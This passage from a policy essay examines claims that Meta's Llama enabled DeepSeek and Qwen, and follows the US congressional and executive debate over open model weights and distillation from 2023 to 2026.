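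A common rule of thumb gives nearly the same ratio. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of weights active for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens:

- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>
- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>

DeepSeek and Meta trained their models on similar amounts of text, so most of the difference in training computation comes from the number of active weights. V3 also takes less computation to run, because it uses 37 billion weights at a time, about 9 percent of Llama's 405 billion. But it needs more memory, because a computer has to keep all 671 billion of its weights loaded.

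The ratio Wynn-Williams used to support her warning is better evidence of how the two models differ than of whether DeepSeek depended on Llama. The calculation for V3 assumes that DeepSeek did all the pre-training itself and still comes out at a tenth of Llama's total, so the low total doesn't imply that DeepSeek started from Meta's work. The difference comes largely from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which Llama 3.1 does not have.

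GPU hours also leave out much of what a lab spends. DeepSeek's total does not include its earlier experiments, and knowledge from Meta's papers could have let it skip some.

### Qwen

Alibaba released Qwen 3 at the end of April 2025, three months after the Amazon post and the Wired article appeared, so neither could have supported what Wynn-Williams wrote about the model.

Alibaba's reports give her a better argument about architecture. In the first Qwen report, from September 2023, the company's researchers said they had adopted Llama's approach and described their design as a set of changes to it. They used RMSNorm, SwiGLU and rotary embeddings, and pre-trained their own weights on up to 3 trillion tokens. The Qwen 3 models keep all three components and add grouped-query attention, so they are closer to Llama's architecture than R1 is. The largest Qwen 3 models also use a mixture of experts,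 which is why *Assembly of Experts* groups Qwen 3 with Mixtral and V3.

Qwen 3's weights are Alibaba's own as well. The company reports pre-training the models on about 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1, and says it generated some of that text with earlier Qwen models. "Built on" fairly describes how Qwen's design began, but it is misleading if a senator takes it to mean that Alibaba downloaded Llama and improved it.

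### What Llama did give Chinese developers

Llama plausibly helped DeepSeek a good deal without supplying any of R1's weights. In early 2023 a new laboratory had to make many choices about layers, sizes and training settings, which are expensive to test on large models. Meta's researchers had published one combination that worked, with the settings for several sizes of model, so DeepSeek could adopt it and spend its effort elsewhere. DeepSeek released a model with 67 billion weights less than five months after becoming a company, although its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had already been working on AI and buying chips.

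Meta also supplied tools. DeepSeek published that first model in the format of PyTorch, a free software library that began at Facebook and that most AI researchers use to build and train models. Because the design matched Llama's, people could immediately run the model with software written for Llama. DeepSeek's researchers also used Llama to judge their own work. In *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), they compared an early mixture-of-experts model with Llama 2 7B, which was trained on the same number of tokens. Their model did better on most tests with about 40 percent of the computation, and they concluded that the new design was worth pursuing.

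Llama attracted other Chinese developers for similar reasons. *MediaGPT* (2023), a paper about a model for Chinese media, cites Llama's available code, adaptability and fairly low computing requirements.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made much the same argument in public. He wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had benefited from open research and open-source work, such as PyTorch and Llama. He meant this as praise for openness and added that everyone could now benefit from DeepSeek's published work. His remark supports the claim that Llama contributed to DeepSeek, but not the claim that DeepSeek was built on Llama. Meta's statement on the day of the hearing did not mention DeepSeek.

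Wynn-Williams's phrase "would not be possible" is hard to defend. Before Llama, Google had described a large model, PaLM, that used both SwiGLU and rotary embeddings. Other groups had released open-weight models, including GPT-J and BLOOM, and several had published their code and training methods. Without Llama, DeepSeek would probably have needed more experiments and time for its first model. The length of the delay is a guess, but a few months seems more likely than several years, given how much was already public. DeepSeek itself developed latent attention and the training method behind R1.

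Meta was soon learning from DeepSeek as well. Zuckerberg told investors on 29 January 2025 that DeepSeek had done several new things that Meta was still digesting, and that Meta hoped to use some of DeepSeek's advances. Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April, four days before the hearing. It was the first Llama to use a mixture of experts, and the larger of the two models released that day sends every token through one shared expert as well as a specialised one. DeepSeek had used shared experts since January 2024. Meta could have taken the idea from elsewhere, since Microsoft researchers had tried something similar in 2022, but Zuckerberg's remarks make some influence from DeepSeek likely.

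## What the testimony changed in the debate over open model weights

Members of Congress had been arguing about Llama's weights for nearly two years when Wynn-Williams testified. By then the main question was whether American companies should keep publishing the weights of strong models that Chinese laboratories, including military ones, could also download. Her claims were directly relevant to that question, but federal policy moved in favour of open weights in the months after the hearing. By 2026 Congress was hearing a different complaint, that Chinese companies were copying closed models.

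### The dispute before the hearing

Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) had made the case against Meta in a letter to Zuckerberg on 6 June 2023, as leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. By then, copies of the first Llama had spread through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The senators argued that a company can update a centralised model and act against abuse, whereas open models "will always be available to bad actors". For example, they said ChatGPT would refuse to write a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, but Llama would write it.

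The letter was about fraud, malware, harassment and other abuse, and did not mention China. It also conceded that open models let outsiders find and fix flaws, and that closed development could leave AI in the hands of a few large firms.

China became central to the debate after Reuters reported on ChatBIT in November 2024. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the story to support the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could have stopped American developers from publishing weights. He said the bill would "keep American AI out of China's hands", according to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*. The bill died when that Congress ended. On 29 January 2025, ten weeks before the hearing, Hawley introduced his own bill to ban trade in AI technology with China. Both men already wanted restrictions before Wynn-Williams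 testified.

The Commerce Department had already set out both sides of the debate. Its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments. The report warns that developers cannot take back published weights or see how people use them. A rival country could save the cost of training a model, learn from its design and run it privately for military work. The report lists signal jamming and combat simulation among the possible uses, and researchers at Chinese state arms companies have explored both with Llama 2. Open weights could also weaken American limits on chip sales, since a country that downloads a trained model does not need the chips to train it.

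On the other side, NTIA argued that if good American models are free, foreign governments and companies have less reason to build their own or adopt Chinese ones. Software, skills and data centres would then develop around American technology, and the United States would have more say over international standards.

NTIA weighed these arguments by marginal risk, meaning the additional harm people could do with open weights compared with closed models or other technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to monitor the risks. It described the marginal risk for military research as unknown.

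Wynn-Williams's claims, even where they are right, do little to settle whether Congress should ban American companies from releasing open model weights. The ChatBIT team used Llama as its base model, and Llama probably saved DeepSeek some time. But to justify a ban, Congress would need to know how much worse off Chinese developers would be without American weights. By April 2025 they could download strong models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, so a ban on new American releases would have denied them less than it would have in 2023.

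Zuckerberg made Meta's case in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that closing models would not keep them from China, because its spies could steal files that fit on a thumb drive, and that American start-ups and universities would be the ones to lose access. The risk of theft is real, but he understated the difference between stealing a model and downloading it. Spies may fail to break into a company, but ChatBIT's makers could download Llama without breaking in. In November 2024, three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

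House witnesses were having much the same argument in April 2025. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, urged Congress to embrace open-source AI. According to the institute's *Testimony in Review*, he said Chinese companies would fill the void without a vibrant American industry. Another witness, Tim Fist, warned that Chinese open models could contain backdoors that nobody has a good way to detect. He also said that DeepSeek "heavily relies on American technologies", so that point did not depend on Wynn-Williams's testimony either.

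### Her argument about Meta's motive

Wynn-Williams added an argument about why Meta might welcome a strong Chinese competitor. When Hawley asked why the company would want to help China with AI, she first repeated that Facebook wanted to please Beijing. She then turned to the contest between open and closed models, in which, she said, "there's a lot of money on the line" and national security was one consideration. A strong Chinese open model, she argued, would let Meta tell Washington that America had to win and that Llama was the American open-source option.

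In the transcript published by Lima-Strong, Hawley then suggested that Llama would matter more if DeepSeek became the main rival to American models, because Llama was the only major American open model. Wynn-Williams agreed that this would put Meta "in a very strong position". Llama was the best-known American open model, but Google and Microsoft had also published weights.

Meta did use DeepSeek in the way she described. On 29 January 2025, Zuckerberg told investors that there would be a global open-source standard and that it was important that it be American. His remarks show that Meta saw an advantage in the argument, but not that it helped a Chinese rival so that it could make that argument.

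The dates also limit what this motive can explain. Meta had no open language model to promote when the alleged briefings began in 2015, so its wish to get Facebook into China explains them better. Meta also could not have released the first Llama in February 2023 to strengthen DeepSeek, which became a company that July. At most, the motive could explain why Meta kept publishing weights after Chinese developers began using them. Even then, the benefit was doubtful, because DeepSeek was competing with Llama for the same developers.

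Senator Klobuchar raised a bill she had sponsored with Senator Grassley to stop large platforms from favouring their own products. Opponents had told her that it would let China dominate, so she asked the heads of the FBI and the CIA at the time. She said they would not endorse the bill but told her that it would not harm national security. Wynn-Williams replied that Meta warned against letting China win while being "the company that's done the most to help China gain a technological advantage".

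Klobuchar then asked whether Facebook was an honest broker when it said that competition reforms would hurt America against China, and admitted the question was a "softball". Wynn-Williams hoped her evidence would help senators "push back very firmly". In her written answers, she called the idea that Big Tech and America have the same interests a "disingenuous and dangerous lie".

If the "value proposition" papers match her description, they are a good reason to distrust Meta when it warns Congress about China. They matter less to the debate over open weights, because people on both sides cite China. McCaul cited it to support restrictions, and Zuckerberg cited it to oppose them. NTIA, which had no commercial stake in Llama, also made the case for American open models. Companies that keep their weights private have a stake too, since limits on open models would remove cheap competitors.

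### The Senate's letters to Meta

Senators had begun to ask Meta about Llama before Wynn-Williams testified. On 1 April 2025, Ron Johnson, the Republican chairman of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025), wrote to Zuckerberg with Blumenthal and Hawley. They cited internal records that the subcommittee had reviewed and press reports about her memoir. One of their seven requests was for all records on the use of Meta's AI models by the People's Liberation Army, DeepSeek or any instrument of the Chinese Communist Party. They gave Meta until 21 April to reply.

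The letter's request was a good one, because the records could show what Meta knew about Chinese use of Llama and when. The press release from Ron Johnson's Senate office, *Sens. Johnson, Blumenthal, Hawley Open Investigation into Meta for Alleged Collaboration* (2025), misdescribes the request as covering models developed "by or in collaboration with the CCP", when it covered models developed by or with Meta. The subcommittee does not appear to have published a report.

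The day after the hearing, Hawley asked Zuckerberg to testify under oath at a second hearing, "A Time for Truth, Part II". His letter, printed in *‘We Look Forward to Hearing the Truth’* (2025), from Josh Hawley's Senate office, begins its list of allegations with the AI briefings and the military use of Meta's technology. The second hearing does not appear to have taken place.

Grassley wrote to Meta on 14 April about its treatment of Wynn-Williams. He asked how many employees had sought to disclose information to the authorities and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) returned to that letter in March 2026. On 22 July, Grassley (2026) complained that Meta had still not responded "fully and completely", which suggests that it had sent a partial answer. He attached a letter in which lawyers for two other Meta whistleblowers wrote that Zuckerberg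 had made it "crystal clear" that he did not want to testify before the committee. They were referring to a hearing on young people's safety on social media, not on China.

Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg again on 16 July 2026. Josh Hawley's Senate office's *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower* (2026) prints the letter, in which her AI claims are much stronger than they were at the hearing:

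| Subject | Wynn-Williams at the hearing | Hawley, April 2025 | Hawley, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for Chinese AI | Meta briefed officials, and Llama "contributed significantly" to Chinese advances | The briefings enabled officials to compete with America | Meta "helped China's development of its own AI models" |
| Military use | China is developing military models that rely on Llama | China has put Meta's AI to military purposes | The Chinese military uses the Chinese models |
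| Meta's motive | "You could say" that a strong Chinese rival is helpful | Not mentioned | Meta acted "in an effort to promote Meta's models" |
| Theft | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The Chinese models "steal IP from Americans" |

Hawley presents everything in the last column as Wynn-Williams's testimony. She had described an incentive, and he claimed that Meta acted on it. Her testimony doesn't mention Chinese models stealing intellectual property. That accusation fits American companies' complaints in 2026 about the copying of their closed models better than it fits Llama, whose weights Meta gave away.

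Hawley made seven requests in this letter. Six concerned the arbitration, the alleged monitoring of Wynn-Williams and Meta's treatment of other employees. The seventh asked Meta to explain in detail, by 14 August 2026, any facts in her testimony that it disputed. This was a fair request, since Meta had called the testimony false without saying which of the AI claims were wrong. Meta does not appear to have published a reply. None of the requests sought records about Llama, the briefings or Meta's decisions to publish weights.

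### Federal policy and Meta's own decisions

The Trump administration soon took a different position on open weights from the one Hawley wanted. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration had issued a rule that controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. In May, about five weeks after the hearing, the Trump administration announced that it was scrapping the whole rule.

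On 23 July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which says that the government should create "a supportive environment for open models" but leaves developers to decide whether to publish weights. The plan says that open models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value", which is close to NTIA's argument of a year earlier. It also recommends helping start-ups and academics get computing power. It does not mention Wynn-Williams. The White House had closed public comments on the plan on 15 March, more than three weeks before she testified.

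A bill, rule or agency report on open weights that cited her testimony would be good evidence of its influence. That year's most important policy document does not cite it, and Hawley's letters cite it but propose nothing about weights. She may have influenced senators or officials in private, but the administration's public decisions went against the conclusion her evidence seemed to support.

The hearing was more closely connected to whistleblower protection than to open weights. Grassley said in his opening remarks that he was working on a bill for AI industry employees, and he introduced one in May 2025. The bill would protect people who report dangers or lawbreaking in AI and would not restrict the release of weights. Wynn-Williams's case gave him a vivid example, though he had started on the bill before she testified.

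Meanwhile, Meta became less committed to openness. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026, the company released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory. It kept the weights private but said it hoped to open later versions.

This change came after the testimony, but other causes explain it better. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers, and Zuckerberg had put new people in charge of Meta's AI work. CNBC reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek's use of parts of Llama's architecture had added to doubts inside Meta about open source. If so, Meta's leaders shared some of Wynn-Williams's concern about what DeepSeek had gained from Llama, but they could have learned about this from DeepSeek's papers without her testimony.

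### Chinese open models and distillation

By late 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese. Some American companies had also become more open. In August 2025, OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Chinese companies do not release the weights of every model, and Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing them.

The success of Chinese models changed what American politicians feared. In 2023 and 2024 they worried that China would build on American weights. According to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press, a speaker at a House cybersecurity hearing warned that developers around the world would build on Chinese models, because they are free and good enough for most work. This helps the case for American open models, as NTIA had argued in 2024. It also weakens the case for restricting them, since Chinese developers now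 have stronger open models at home.

The speaker added that the Chinese models had capabilities distilled from American laboratories. Distillation needs only a model's answers, so it works even when the weights are private. It is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. In February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House select committee on China accusing DeepSeek and other companies of distilling American models through "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", as Mahmood told the committee in April.

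Wynn-Williams and OpenAI both claimed that Chinese companies owe much of their progress to American models. But she blamed Meta for publishing its weights, while OpenAI complained that closed models were being copied. OpenAI can cut off accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, but Meta cannot cut off someone who has already downloaded Llama. If OpenAI's accusation is right, though, keeping weights private protects a model less than supporters of restrictions had hoped.
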